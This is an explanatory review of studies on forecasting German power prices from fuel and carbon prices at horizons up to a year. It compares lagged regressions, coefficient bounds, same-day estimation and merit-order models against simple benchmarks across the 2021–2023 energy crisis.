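Until 2020, German power prices moved around a mean of about 40 EUR/MWh. They surged from mid-2021, as demand recovered from the pandemic and Russia reduced gas deliveries to Europe. At their peak in 2022, they exceeded 800 EUR/MWh. The mean fell to around 100 EUR/MWh in 2023, but prices remained more volatile than before 2020. Gas, coal, oil and carbon prices followed a similar path.

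Ghelasi and Ziel fitted 24 lagged regressions, one for each hour of the day. Each had 17 predictors: seven indicators for weekdays and seasons, four recent power prices, two day-ahead forecasts (one of demand, one of wind and solar output), and front-month futures for gas, coal, oil and carbon. They standardised all the data, then used an elastic net with equal weight on the LASSO and ridge penalties. They estimated the models on a moving window of 1,095 rows and tested them from April 2018 to April 2024, which gives about 52,600 hourly forecasts at each horizon.

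### How the coefficients change with the horizon

Ghelasi and Ziel plotted the regression coefficients for the same hour of the day at horizons from 1 to 360 days, once with data from before the crisis and once with data that included it. The coefficients on wind and solar output, demand and recent power prices shrink quickly as the horizon grows, as one would expect, since tomorrow's wind forecast is irrelevant to the price two months later. But at longer horizons these coefficients sometimes grow again, in no clear pattern. Only the weekday and season coefficients are stable.

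Often one fuel has a large positive coefficient and another a large negative one, so their effects partly cancel. In the data that include the crisis, the coefficients on coal and oil are negative even one day ahead. Taken literally, the coal coefficient would mean that more expensive coal makes power cheaper, which contradicts the merit order.

Offsetting coefficients can fit the past well and still forecast badly. Suppose again that the true power price is 2 × Gas + 28 and that coal has usually cost half as much as gas. Coefficients of 4 on gas and −4 on coal then give almost the same fitted prices as a coefficient of 2 on gas alone. If gas rises by 20 EUR and coal does not change, the power-price forecast rises by 80 EUR instead of 40.

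If the two fuel prices were exactly proportional, an elastic net would not choose large offsetting coefficients, because their penalty is much larger than the penalty on gas alone. Such a pair therefore suggests that the gap between the two fuel prices happened to correlate with later power prices within the estimation window. This can easily occur by chance in three years of data that include one crisis.

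### Artificial random walks

Ghelasi and Ziel then simulated four random walks and white noise (series of independent random draws), none of which had any connection to the power market, and fitted the elastic net with these alongside the real predictors. At long horizons, and especially after the crisis, the elastic net did not always shrink the coefficients on the artificial series to zero. The coefficients on the random walks could be as large as those on the fuel prices.

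The way Ghelasi and Ziel chose the penalty strength, λ, helps explain this. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead of cross-validation. The value of λ with the lowest BIC wins, where

BIC = T × log(average squared error) + k × log(T)

and k is the number of predictors kept. With T = 1,095, each extra predictor adds 7.0 to the second term. To pay for itself, it has to reduce the average squared error by only 0.64%, which for a single predictor means a correlation of about 0.08 with the power price.

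That threshold works well for white noise. With 1,095 independent observations, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.03, so a useless predictor passes less than 1% of the time. For two unrelated random walks, the standard deviation is 0.49, and a useless predictor passes about 90% of the time. This calculation ignores shrinkage and the other predictors, but the difference is so large that neither is likely to matter much.

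The BIC formula counts every row as a separate observation. At a 360-day horizon, however, the window covers only about three separate spans, and with T = 3 a predictor would have to remove 31% of the squared error to lower the BIC. At a one-day horizon, counting every row does little harm, because recent power and fuel prices already account for the price level and leave little for an artificial random walk to fit.

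The experiment illustrates this mistake but does not measure how often the elastic net makes it, which would require many sets of artificial series. The artificial series also had an advantage because they could take any coefficient, whereas Ghelasi and Ziel limited the sign and size of the fuel coefficients in this test. Even so, the result is what one would expect from Granger and Newbold's simulations, in which four unrelated random walks accounted for 55% of the variation in a fifth. A large gas coefficient at 360 days is therefore no evidence that today's gas price helps forecast next year's power price. The experiment also does not show that gas is useless at that horizon, since a real effect and a chance one can produce the same coefficient.

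### Accuracy against simple benchmarks

The table gives the RMSE in EUR/MWh for the whole test period. The lagged regression is the full version, without the coefficient limits used in the regression in changes.

| Days ahead | Lagged regression | Regression in changes | No-change forecast | Weekday average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.17 | 26.68 | 39.46 | 76.95 |
| 30 | 60.54 | 65.31 | 61.84 | 77.79 |
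| 90 | 74.79 | 77.20 | 72.62 | 78.78 |
| 180 | 109.35 | 91.38 | 87.25 | 79.68 |
| 360 | 187.91 | 101.30 | 98.38 | 80.17 |

One day ahead, the lagged regression's RMSE is 39% lower than the no-change forecast's. At 30 days it is only 2% lower, and at 90 days the no-change forecast is slightly better. At 120 days the regression's RMSE is 78.44, and soon after that the weekday average becomes more accurate than the regression. At 360 days, the regression's RMSE is more than twice the weekday average's.

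If power prices behave like a random walk, the squared error of the no-change forecasts should grow by the same amount with each extra day of horizon, once the weather has had time to change. It grows by about 24 a day between 30 and 90 days and by about 26 a day between 90 and 180 days, which fits a random walk well. Between 180 and 360 days it grows by only about 11 a day.

The weekday average is also more accurate than it would be if prices followed a random walk. If random-walk shocks added 25 to the squared error every day, a three-year average should have an RMSE of at least 135 EUR at 360 days, but its actual RMSE is 80 EUR. Over these six years, German power prices therefore behaved like a random walk for about half a year and then partly returned to their earlier level. This may be a lasting feature of the market, or it may just reflect one crisis that began and ended within the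 test period.

### Forecasts with and without fuel prices

The lagged regression contains 13 predictors besides fuel prices, so comparing it with the benchmarks does not isolate the effect of fuel prices. Ghelasi and Ziel therefore also fitted regressions with and without the four fuel and carbon prices, leaving out demand and the seasonal terms in both cases. The errors are close to those of their version with limits on the coefficients, so negative fuel coefficients probably do not explain the differences. The table gives the RMSE in EUR/MWh for each year.

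| Year | 90 days, no fuels | 90 days, fuels | 90 days, fuels, in changes | 360 days, no fuels | 360 days, fuels | 360 days, fuels, in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20.25 | 17.65 | 21.64 | 23.99 | 24.00 | 26.27 |
| 2019 | 13.73 | 16.48 | 21.35 | 14.34 | 14.51 | 22.79 |
| 2020 | 16.36 | 19.97 | 22.28 | 16.15 | 17.30 | 22.37 |
| 2021 | 71.53 | 62.81 | 67.75 | 92.76 | 97.60 | 95.43 |
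| 2022 | 213.56 | 159.06 | 202.02 | 253.16 | 245.72 | 199.91 |
| 2023 | 73.03 | 105.49 | 94.70 | 609.41 | 576.04 | 197.93 |
| 2024 | 58.23 | 77.64 | 54.78 | 119.13 | 162.18 | 68.44 |

At a 90-day horizon, including fuel prices reduced the RMSE by 26% in 2022 but raised it by 44% in 2023. In 2022 the price level was changing fast, and current fuel prices carried information about the new level that older power prices lacked. The 2023 forecasts used estimation windows in which high fuel prices had usually preceded even higher power prices, but in 2023 prices fell.

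Including fuel prices reduced the RMSE of day-ahead forecasts by 2% to 19% in every year from 2018 to 2023, but raised it by 12% in early 2024.

At 90 days, fuel prices made the forecasts worse in four of the seven calendar years. But when each year is weighted by its number of test days, they reduced the overall RMSE from about 98 to 84 EUR, because the gain in 2022 was so large. Even at 360 days, they reduced it from about 273 to 261 EUR. A forecaster who mainly wanted to avoid large errors would therefore have kept fuel prices in this regression at every horizon in the comparison, although the weekday average was a far better choice for a year ahead.

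The table's 609.41 for 2023 comes from a regression that omits fuel prices but includes recent power prices, which also wander for long periods. A lagged regression on last year's power price has as few separate spans of data as one on last year's gas price, so its coefficient can be just as wrong. Removing fuel prices therefore does not fix long-horizon errors if other persistent predictors stay in the regression.

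### Why forecasts for 2023 were so high

In the summer of 2022, two versions of the lagged regression predicted power prices above 2,000 EUR/MWh for the summer of 2023. Ghelasi and Ziel explain that fitting the very high prices of 2022 with the much lower predictor values from 2021 produced coefficients that were far too large.

Suppose gas in the one-plant market costs 20 EUR in the first year, 50 in the second and 130 in the third, so that power costs 68, 128 and then 288 EUR/MWh. A regression of the power price on the previous year's gas price has two observations: power cost 128 EUR after gas had cost 20, and 288 EUR after gas had cost 50. The slope is 160/30, or 5.3, although a 1 EUR rise in the gas price actually raises the power price by 2 EUR. With gas now at 130 EUR, the regression forecasts a power price of about 715 EUR/MWh for the fourth year, compared with the 288 EUR/MWh that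 power will cost if gas stays at 130 EUR.

In effect, the regression assumes that prices will rise as steeply in the next year as they did in the last. Ghelasi and Ziel partly defend the high forecasts, noting that nobody knew in 2022 that prices would fall and that a further rise was not implausible. That defence seems generous for forecasts above 2,000 EUR/MWh, because gas in the one-plant market would have to cost almost 1,000 EUR/MWh to produce such a price.

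### What differencing achieved

Differencing avoided the worst of these errors. At 360 days, the regression in changes had an RMSE of 198 EUR in 2023, about a third of that of the regression in levels. In the calm years, it did worse than the regression in levels. In 2019, its RMSE at 360 days was 22.79 EUR, compared with 14.51 in levels, because power prices kept returning to about 40 EUR/MWh and a regression in changes does not model a return to a fixed level.

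One day ahead, differencing did not reduce forecast errors once the regression included fuel prices, but at long horizons it often did. Ghelasi and Ziel interpret this as evidence that fuel prices account for the nonstationary part of the power price at short horizons but not at long ones.

However, their version of differencing is an unusual one for long horizons. The regression predicts the change in the power price on the delivery day alone, and the forecast adds that one change to today's price:

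Forecast(t+h) = Price(t) + predicted change from day t+h−1 to day t+h

At a horizon of 360 days, this leaves out the expected changes on the 359 days in between, so the forecast must stay close to today's price whatever the predictors are. In the differenced regressions, adding fuel prices changed the yearly RMSE by no more than about half a percent at any horizon.

This form of differencing may also disturb the weekly pattern. A forecast made on a Friday for 360 days ahead is for a Monday. Suppose power normally costs 80 EUR on weekdays and 60 EUR on Sundays. The regression adds the usual Sunday-to-Monday change of 20 EUR to the latest price of 80 EUR and forecasts 100 EUR. The no-change benchmark uses the latest Monday price, which is 80 EUR. Such errors could explain why the regression in changes did 3% to 6% worse than the no-change forecast at horizons from 30 to 360 days.

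A more informative test would be to regress the price change over the full horizon, Price(t+h) − Price(t), on today's predictors, as Mark did for exchange rates. The German results support differencing as a way to avoid extreme forecasts, but they do not show whether fuel prices can predict how much power prices will change over a year.

### One market and one price spike

A few months strongly influenced these results. For the full lagged regression, 2022 and 2023 together account for about 90% of the squared error at 360 days. The large number of forecasts does little to offset this, because all 24 hours of a day depend on the same fuel prices and six years contain only about six separate year-ahead outcomes.

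The exact size of the failure is uncertain for another reason. At 360 days, the full lagged regression has an RMSE of 254.37 EUR in 2022 and 450.42 EUR in 2023. Those two years make up a third of the test, so the overall RMSE should be at least 211 EUR even if the other years had no error, but the paper reports 187.91 EUR. The yearly and overall results must average the errors in different ways, so it is safer to compare yearly figures with each other, and overall figures with each other, than to compare one kind with the other.

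One price spike can distort even the parts of a regression that look reliable, such as seasonal averages. Before 2021, German power was slightly cheaper in summer than in autumn or winter, as solar output would suggest. The crisis peaked in mid-2022, so summer becomes the most expensive season in averages that include it. A forecaster using those averages would expect high summer prices only because of when the crisis happened.

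Fuel prices made some forecasts worse even before the crisis. They raised the RMSE at 90 days by 20% in 2019 and 22% in 2020, and at 180 days by 27% and 18%. So fuel prices can harm forecasts at horizons of a few months or more even without the spike, although the spike alone explains the enormous errors at 360 days.

### Other tests beyond a month

Few other studies have examined the same question. Ghelasi and Ziel reviewed about three dozen papers published since 2018 that forecast power prices more than a day ahead, and most had horizons between a week and a month. Among these, only Gabrielli and colleagues (2022) used fuel prices at a horizon longer than a month. They forecast yearly average prices in the UK, Germany, Sweden and Denmark with data from 2015 to 2019, so their study covers neither hourly prices nor the crisis. Abroun and colleagues (2024) forecast monthly prices up to seven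 months ahead in four south-east European countries during 2021 and 2022, using only past power prices.

Fuel prices helped more in two studies of other markets. Maciejowska and Weron (2015), in *Short- and mid-term forecasting of baseload electricity prices in the UK*, compared several models over a three-year test period, using data from April 2009 to December 2013. Adding fuel prices significantly improved the forecasts. Gas prices helped most up to a few business days ahead, and coal prices in the medium term. Carbon prices generally did not help.

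The German regressions with limits on their coefficients showed a similar order, with gas most important at short horizons and coal gaining importance between 30 and 90 days, even though the two studies cover different countries and periods. Coal prices may change more slowly than gas prices, so today's coal price stays informative for longer. Coal may also act as a proxy for gas when the two have moved together, and neither study can rule this out.

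The other favourable result comes from northern Italy. Bashiri Behmiri, in *Renewable sources and short-to mid-term electricity price forecasting*, found that demand, the import price and the gas price were important for forecasting daily power prices, while wind and solar output helped modestly and hydropower did not help. The gas price should be more useful in Italy than in Germany, because gas plants set the power price far more often in Italy. The finding covers a range of horizons, so it is also compatible with the German results, in which fuel prices helped one day ahead and sometimes at 90 days.

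*Are low frequency macroeconomic variables important for high frequency electricity prices?* (2020) found that industrial production and surveys of purchasing managers were also more important at short horizons than at long ones for predicting daily electricity prices in Germany and Italy. It tested horizons from 1 to 28 days, the longest of which is slightly shorter than the horizon at which the German lagged regression lost its advantage over the no-change forecast.

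The German study appeared in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* in 2025, and there seems to be no replication so far. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), whose reference list gives the study's publication details, forecasts day-ahead prices. Ghelasi and Ziel's follow-up, *A data-driven merit order* (2025), estimates a model of the merit order from German day-ahead data and does not repeat the comparison across horizons.

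The data for a replication already exist. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) uses the same four fuel and carbon prices for Germany, Poland and Spain, with public data from January 2017 to December 2025, but only to forecast day-ahead prices. With a window of 1,095 rows, the data would allow year-ahead forecasts for 2022 to 2025 in all three countries. Poland would be a useful contrast because a much larger share of its power comes from coal.

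Extending such a test to 2026, when gas prices rose sharply again, would add a second price spike. The estimation windows for the 2026 forecasts would include the 2022 crisis, so the results would show whether coefficients estimated from one crisis improve or worsen forecasts in the next.

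## Bounds on coefficients and same-day estimation, 2024 to 2026

In the German lagged regressions, some fuel coefficients were physically impossible, such as a negative effect of coal prices on power prices. Ghelasi and Ziel restricted each coefficient to a physically possible range. They also estimated the effect of fuel by comparing power and fuel prices on the same day instead of up to a year apart. The restrictions gave a modest improvement. Same-day estimation almost halved the year-ahead error, but the plain weekday average was still more accurate at that horizon.

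### Limits from plant efficiencies

A plant's fuel coefficient is the amount of fuel it burns per MWh of electricity, so the least efficient plant determines the upper limit. For gas, Ghelasi and Ziel assume a lowest efficiency of 0.25, which gives a limit of 1/0.25 = 4. Traders quote coal per tonne and oil per barrel, so the limits for these fuels also need a conversion, with 8.141 MWh of heat in a tonne of coal and 1.7 MWh in a barrel of oil. Old lignite (brown coal) plants determine the limit for CO2 because they emit the most per MWh of electricity.

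| Price | Amount per MWh of heat | Lowest efficiency | Upper limit on coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, EUR/MWh | 1 MWh | 0.25 | 4 |
| Coal, EUR/tonne | 0.123 tonnes | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Oil, EUR/barrel | 0.588 barrels | 0.24 | 2.45 |
| CO2, EUR/tonne | 0.4 tonnes | 0.30 | 1.33 |

The lower limit on each fuel-price coefficient is zero, because a more expensive fuel cannot make power cheaper. The coefficient on demand must also be at least zero, and the coefficient on wind and solar output must be at most zero.

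One version of the paper lists limits of 0.123 for coal and 0.588 for oil, which are the values before dividing by efficiency. A coal plant would have to be 100% efficient to stay within the coal limit. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives 0.35 and 2.45, but it is unclear which values produced the reported forecasts.

### Why past power prices need limits too

Restricting only the fuel coefficients is not enough, because lagged power prices contain nearly the same information as fuel prices. Ghelasi and Ziel found that lagged power prices took over the role of the restricted fuels, so they restricted the power-price coefficients as well.

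In the one-plant market's four-year gas crisis, the regression on last year's gas price had a slope of −1 and an intercept of 198, so it forecast a power price of 168 EUR/MWh when the correct price was 88. A lower limit of zero on the gas coefficient rules out that slope. But last year's power price was 2 × Gas + 28, so a coefficient of −0.5 on that price and an intercept of 212 give exactly the same forecasts. If both coefficients must be at least zero, the forecast becomes the average price of 141 EUR/MWh, which is still too high because the limits rule out the wrong sign but don't produce the right slope.

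Other coefficients can offset an upper limit just as easily. In the example where gas rose from 20 to 50 and then 130 EUR, the regression had a slope of 5.3 and forecast a power price of 715 EUR/MWh. Limiting the gas coefficient to 4 lowers the forecast to 588 EUR/MWh, still about twice the 288 EUR/MWh that power would cost if gas stayed at 130. A coefficient of 2.67 on last year's power price would bring the forecast back to 715. The same version of the paper lists no upper limit on the coefficients of past power prices, so its bounds may have allowed this.

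### A small gain on average

The limits lowered the RMSE of the lagged regression at every horizon in this comparison.

| Days ahead | No limits | Limits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60.54 | 56.00 | 7.5% |
| 90 | 74.79 | 70.16 | 6.2% |
| 180 | 109.35 | 102.57 | 6.2% |
| 360 | 187.91 | 178.46 | 5.0% |

One day ahead, the bounds on coefficients reduced the average absolute error only from 16.60 to 16.58 EUR, because most coefficients were already plausible.

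The limits help only a little at a year ahead because they exclude impossible values but leave spurious ones inside the permitted range. In the running example, where the true gas coefficient is 2, year-ahead estimates from a three-year window had a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, about a third are negative, and the lower limit raises these to zero. Fewer than 1% exceed the upper limit of 4, so that limit rarely matters. The other two thirds are scattered between 0 and 4, and the limits leave them unchanged, however inaccurate they are.

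The limits also apply to each fuel separately, although a plant burns only one fuel at a time. With gas at 100 EUR/MWh, coal at 122 EUR per tonne, oil at 80 EUR per barrel and CO2 at 70 EUR per tonne, the four price terms add up to 732 EUR/MWh when every coefficient is at its upper limit. The most expensive real plant at these prices, an old gas plant, would cost about 456 EUR/MWh to run. A tighter, joint limit would require the gas, coal and oil coefficients, each divided by its maximum, to add up to no more than 1, because the shares of hours in which each fuel sets the price cannot add up to more than 100%.

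Limiting each coefficient separately probably also explains why the coefficients on two carbon contracts added up to far more than 1.33 in the regressions with a wider set of futures.

The yearly RMSE at 360 days shows how uneven the effect was.

| Year | No limits | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.39 | 21.71 |
| 2019 | 29.47 | 13.89 |
| 2020 | 39.15 | 15.06 |
| 2021 | 96.40 | 95.18 |
| 2022 | 254.37 | 229.21 |
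| 2023 | 450.42 | 576.03 |
| 2024 | 257.62 | 141.36 |

In 2019 and 2020 the limits cut the error by more than half, but in 2023 they raised it by 28%. The forecasts above 2,000 EUR/MWh for the summer of 2023 came from regressions with limits. A likely reason is that negative coefficients on some fuels had partly offset the excessive positive ones on others, and the limits removed only the negative ones.

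That one year puts the overall gain in doubt. Weighting the yearly figures by their number of test days gives an RMSE of about 222 EUR without limits and 258 EUR with them, the reverse of the paper's overall result. The average absolute error fell from 163.87 to 130.45 EUR with the limits, and it also falls when calculated from the yearly figures. So the limits improved the typical year-ahead forecast but did not prevent the largest errors.

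The bounds made the coefficients easier to interpret up to about eight months ahead. Oil mattered most at horizons of 90 to 210 days. Carbon was important at short horizons, became less so, and was important again after six to eight months. Beyond eight months, fuels entered and left the regression in no clear pattern, which Ghelasi and Ziel take as a sign that spurious effects remained.

### Same-day estimation

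The second remedy changes which prices the regression compares. It has two steps. The forecaster first fits the power price to the fuel prices, demand and renewable output of the same day:

Price(t) = a + b × Gas(t) + c × CO2(t) + d × Demand(t) − w × Renewables(t) + other terms + error(t)

The other terms include coal, oil, weekdays and seasons. To forecast the price h days ahead, the forecaster keeps these coefficients and replaces each input with its expected value on the delivery day. Ghelasi and Ziel use futures prices for the fuels and seasonal forecasts for demand and renewables.

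The seasonal forecasts come from smooth curves fitted to at least three years of data. The curves vary with the time of day and year, and for demand also with the day of the week. A linear trend allows for new wind and solar farms and for the slow decline in German demand. It is possible to forecast a year ahead that January will be windier than July and noon sunnier than midnight, but not how windy a particular day will be.

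At long horizons, a lagged regression's coefficient on tomorrow's wind forecast shrinks to zero, so the regression misses the effect of wind altogether. Suppose each extra GW of wind lowers the power price by 1 EUR, and average wind output is 20 GW in winter and 12 GW in summer. A forecaster can estimate this effect from same-day data, because output varies so much from day to day. The forecaster can then lower the winter forecast by 8 EUR relative to summer, and by a further 5 EUR if new wind farms will add 5 GW of average output.

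Same-day estimation makes the coefficients for fuels much more precise. In the four-year crisis example, the same-day pairs of gas and power prices are 30 and 88, 100 and 228, 40 and 108, and 30 and 88. They lie exactly on the line 2 × Gas + 28. If gas stays at 30 EUR, the forecast for the next year is 88 EUR/MWh, which is correct, instead of 168. In the example of steadily rising gas prices, the forecast is 288 EUR/MWh instead of 715.

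In the running example, the same-day gas coefficient is as precise as the one-day coefficient in a lagged regression. Even if gas is 20 EUR from its average, the estimation error typically moves the power price forecast by only 0.4 EUR. Same-day estimation therefore removes nearly all the estimation error, but it does not reduce the error from fuel shocks between today and the delivery day, which is about 38 EUR for a year-ahead forecast.

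Fuel switching, new wind farms and fuel prices that move together can still make the coefficients wrong. The German model also kept one part of the lagged regression, since its predictors included power prices from h days before the delivery day, although same-day fuel prices leave less for these past prices to explain.

### How much same-day estimation helped

Ghelasi and Ziel also tested an intermediate version that used same-day data for demand and renewables but still used lagged fuel prices. The table compares the RMSE of the three regressions with that of the two simple benchmarks.

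| Days ahead | Lagged, with limits | Same-day demand and renewables | Same-day fuels as well | No-change forecast | Weekday average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56.00 | 57.22 | 54.36 | 61.84 | 77.79 |
| 90 | 70.16 | 70.43 | 66.34 | 72.62 | 78.78 |
| 180 | 102.57 | 104.85 | 80.56 | 87.25 | 79.68 |
| 360 | 178.46 | 186.45 | 97.29 | 98.38 | 80.17 |

The intermediate version was slightly less accurate than the lagged regression at all four horizons, so better seasonal information alone did not help. Almost all of the improvement came from using same-day fuel prices, which cut the RMSE at 360 days from 186.45 to 97.29 EUR.

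One day ahead, same-day estimation did worse than the original lagged regression, with an RMSE of 29.09 EUR compared with 24.17. Same-day estimation used seasonal averages for wind and demand, while the lagged regression used next-day forecasts. The lagged regression with limits on its coefficients still had a lower average absolute error than same-day estimation at 14 days, but a higher one at 30.

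In the paper's results, same-day estimation was more accurate than the weekday averages only up to about 150 days. The averages were slightly more accurate at 180 days, and their RMSE was 18% lower at 360 days. These results do not support the paper's claim that same-day estimation is slightly better at long horizons.

At 360 days, same-day estimation had almost the same RMSE as the no-change forecast. This is expected because both methods carry today's price level forward, one through fuel futures and the other through the power price itself. Ghelasi and Ziel see the strong results of same-day estimation as evidence that power prices behave like a martingale, a series whose latest value is the best forecast of its future values. The simple benchmarks showed that this description fits only the first few months.

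A further variant left out fuel prices and past power prices, and used only same-day demand and renewables, the weekday and the season. Its RMSE at 360 days was 78.88 EUR, which is 19% lower than with fuel and past power prices and slightly lower than the weekday average's. The claim about beating the averages is therefore true of a model without fuel prices. Because this variant also omits past power prices, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping fuel prices.

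Which method did best in each year seems to have depended on whether prices were rising or falling. At 90 days, the RMSE of same-day estimation was 17% higher than that of the lagged regression with limits in 2021 and 12% higher in 2022, but 25% lower in 2023 and 38% lower in early 2024. The lagged regression tends to extrapolate a rise, which helped while prices were climbing but made its forecasts worse once they fell. At 360 days, same-day estimation reduced the 2023 error from 576 to 181 EUR, so it protects well against absurd forecasts after a price surge. In the calm years from 2018 to 2020, its error was somewhat higher than that of the lagged regression with limits, for instance 19.93 EUR compared with 15.06 EUR in 2020.

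### A merit order with estimated parameters

A linear regression gives gas the same coefficient whether gas plants are setting the price or idle. *A data-driven merit order*, the later paper by Ghelasi and Ziel, drops this assumption. It builds the supply curve plant type by plant type and chooses the plants' characteristics so that the resulting prices match past prices as closely as possible.

Each plant type has a lowest and a highest efficiency, which give a range of running costs. With gas at 30 EUR/MWh, CO2 at 70 EUR per tonne and an emission factor of 0.2 tonnes per MWh of fuel, gas and carbon together cost 44 EUR per MWh of fuel. Leaving aside other costs, efficiencies from 0.40 to 0.25 give running costs from 110 to 176 EUR per MWh of electricity. The model spreads the available gas capacity evenly over this range, so when half of it is running, the most expensive gas plant in use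 costs 143 EUR/MWh. The model then adds up the capacity of all plant types available at each price, and the power price is the one at which this total meets demand.

The effect of gas on the power price now depends on demand. If only gas plants are at the margin, the gas coefficient is 2.5 when the most efficient plant sets the price, 3.25 halfway through the range from most to least efficient, and 4 when the least efficient plant sets it. The coefficient is zero when another fuel sets the price. The model switches from gas to coal as soon as their relative costs change, a switch that would break a linear relation.

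In a classic merit order model, experts fix the efficiencies in advance. Here, the experts' values are the starting point for a search that minimises the average absolute error over one year of hourly prices. The search also estimates the lowest and highest bids from wind and solar farms. Further parameters correct for small plants missing from official capacity data, split gas plants into two types, add hydropower and net imports, and set the share of each plant type that runs whatever the price. The classic model is one choice of these parameters, so a complete search would return the experts' values if those were best. This search tried about 3,600 combinations in an hour, so it may miss the best choice.

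Ghelasi and Ziel estimated the parameters on data from October 2022 to October 2023 and tested them on day-ahead prices over the following year.

| Model | Average absolute error, EUR/MWh |
|---|---|
| Data-driven merit order | 11.83 |
| LASSO | 13.11 |
| Boosted decision trees | 13.96 |
| Classic merit order | 16.36 |
| Neural network | 18.56 |
| No-change forecast | 24.96 |

The merit order did this without past power prices, which the LASSO, the trees and the neural network all used. However, the 11.83 figure comes from the version with the lowest error in the test year, which a forecaster could not have identified beforehand. That version leaves out the share of plants that always run. The full model includes this share, and the model's errors average about 14.9 EUR across the paper's 20 groups of hours, which is worse than LASSO's result. Training errors generally fell with each added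 parameter, so a forecaster choosing on past data might well have picked the full model.

The parameters are also hard to take literally. In the best version, the highest efficiency is 0.68 for lignite plants and 0.78 for oil plants, compared with expert estimates of 0.43 and 0.44. The lowest efficiency for coal is 0.17, half the experts' figure. The search allowed efficiencies up to 1, so these estimates probably compensate for something missing from the model. Like a spurious regression coefficient, a parameter that does this may stop working when fuel prices change.

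The test is encouraging for year-ahead forecasts in one respect: the parameters stayed fixed for a year after estimation and still gave accurate prices, so the relation between fuel and power seems to have been fairly stable from late 2023 to late 2024. But throughout that year the model received recent fuel prices and day-ahead forecasts of demand and renewables. A real year-ahead forecast would need a fuel price, a demand level and a list of working plants for a date twelve months away. *A data-driven merit order* leaves longer horizons to future research, and its test covers only one year after the crisis, which is too short to establish how well the model would work at those horizons.

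### Feeding a market model into a regression

A more common way to combine engineering and statistics is to run a full market model and use its price as a predictor in a regression. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (Ben Amor, Möbius and Müsgens, 2024) does this for German day-ahead prices. Its market model covers most of Europe and finds the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour, allowing for start-up costs, storage and trade between countries. The model's price is the cost of supplying one more MWh.

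This helps when fuel prices move together. The market model already combines gas, coal and carbon into a single running cost, so the regression doesn't have to divide the effect between them. In the one-plant market, the model's price would be 2 × Gas + 0.4 × CO2, and its coefficient in the regression would be 1.

*Bridging Fundamental model with the econometric approach for electricity price forecasting* (Ben Amor, Möbius and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to the crisis and the years after it. The table shows the day-ahead RMSE in EUR/MWh. The six inputs are demand, wind, solar, gas, coal and carbon. Both statistical methods average several fitted models and also use past power prices.

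| Model | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market model alone | 9.37 | 77.32 | 28.69 |
| Neural networks, six inputs | 7.19 | 29.26 | 22.80 |
| Neural networks, six inputs and model price | 5.89 | 27.30 | 22.18 |
| Neural networks, model price only | 6.24 | 30.82 | 22.12 |
| LASSO, six inputs | 6.82 | 35.56 | 23.82 |
| LASSO, six inputs and model price | 6.10 | 37.15 | 22.15 |
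| LASSO, model price only | 6.27 | 36.96 | 23.01 |

In 2019 and 2020, the market model's single price was more useful than the six inputs it summarises. Adding this price to the six inputs reduced the neural networks' RMSE by 18%, but the reduction shrank to 7% during the crisis and 3% afterwards. For LASSO, adding the price raised the RMSE slightly during the crisis, although it lowered the average absolute error from 22.82 to 20.12 EUR.

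The abstract of the 2024 paper states that the market model's price improved every statistical model, but the paper's results show that two of the weaker ones got worse. One was a random forest (an average of many decision trees), whose RMSE rose from 14.58 to 16.63 EUR.

The market model's RMSE of 77 EUR in 2021 and 2022 is a reason for caution about longer horizons. The model used current fuel prices and detailed data on power plants to forecast only one day ahead, yet its error was more than twice that of either statistical method. Past power prices probably helped the statistical methods correct for whatever the market model missed. That correction would be much weaker a year ahead, because the latest available power price would be a year old by the delivery day.

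These hybrids are hard to rank against the data-driven merit order because the test periods only partly overlap. In 2023 and 2024, the neural networks that used the market model's price had an average absolute error of 10.95 EUR, somewhat below the merit order's 11.83. *A data-driven merit order* criticises hybrids for treating the market model as a separate first stage, because the regression that follows can still distort the effects of fuel in ways that contradict the merit order. Its own model avoids this second stage.

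Few hybrids have been tested at long horizons. *A data-driven merit order* lists one by Bello and colleagues from 2016 that forecast Spanish prices up to a year ahead, using data from 2012 to 2014, well before the energy crisis. At that horizon, the forecaster again has to choose between lagged and same-day data. If the regression is fitted to market-model prices calculated from each day's actual fuel prices, the hybrid is a form of same-day estimation with a more realistic supply curve. If the market-model prices are calculated from year-old fuel prices, the coefficient on them is as unreliable as the coefficient on gas was, because the data cover few separate spans.
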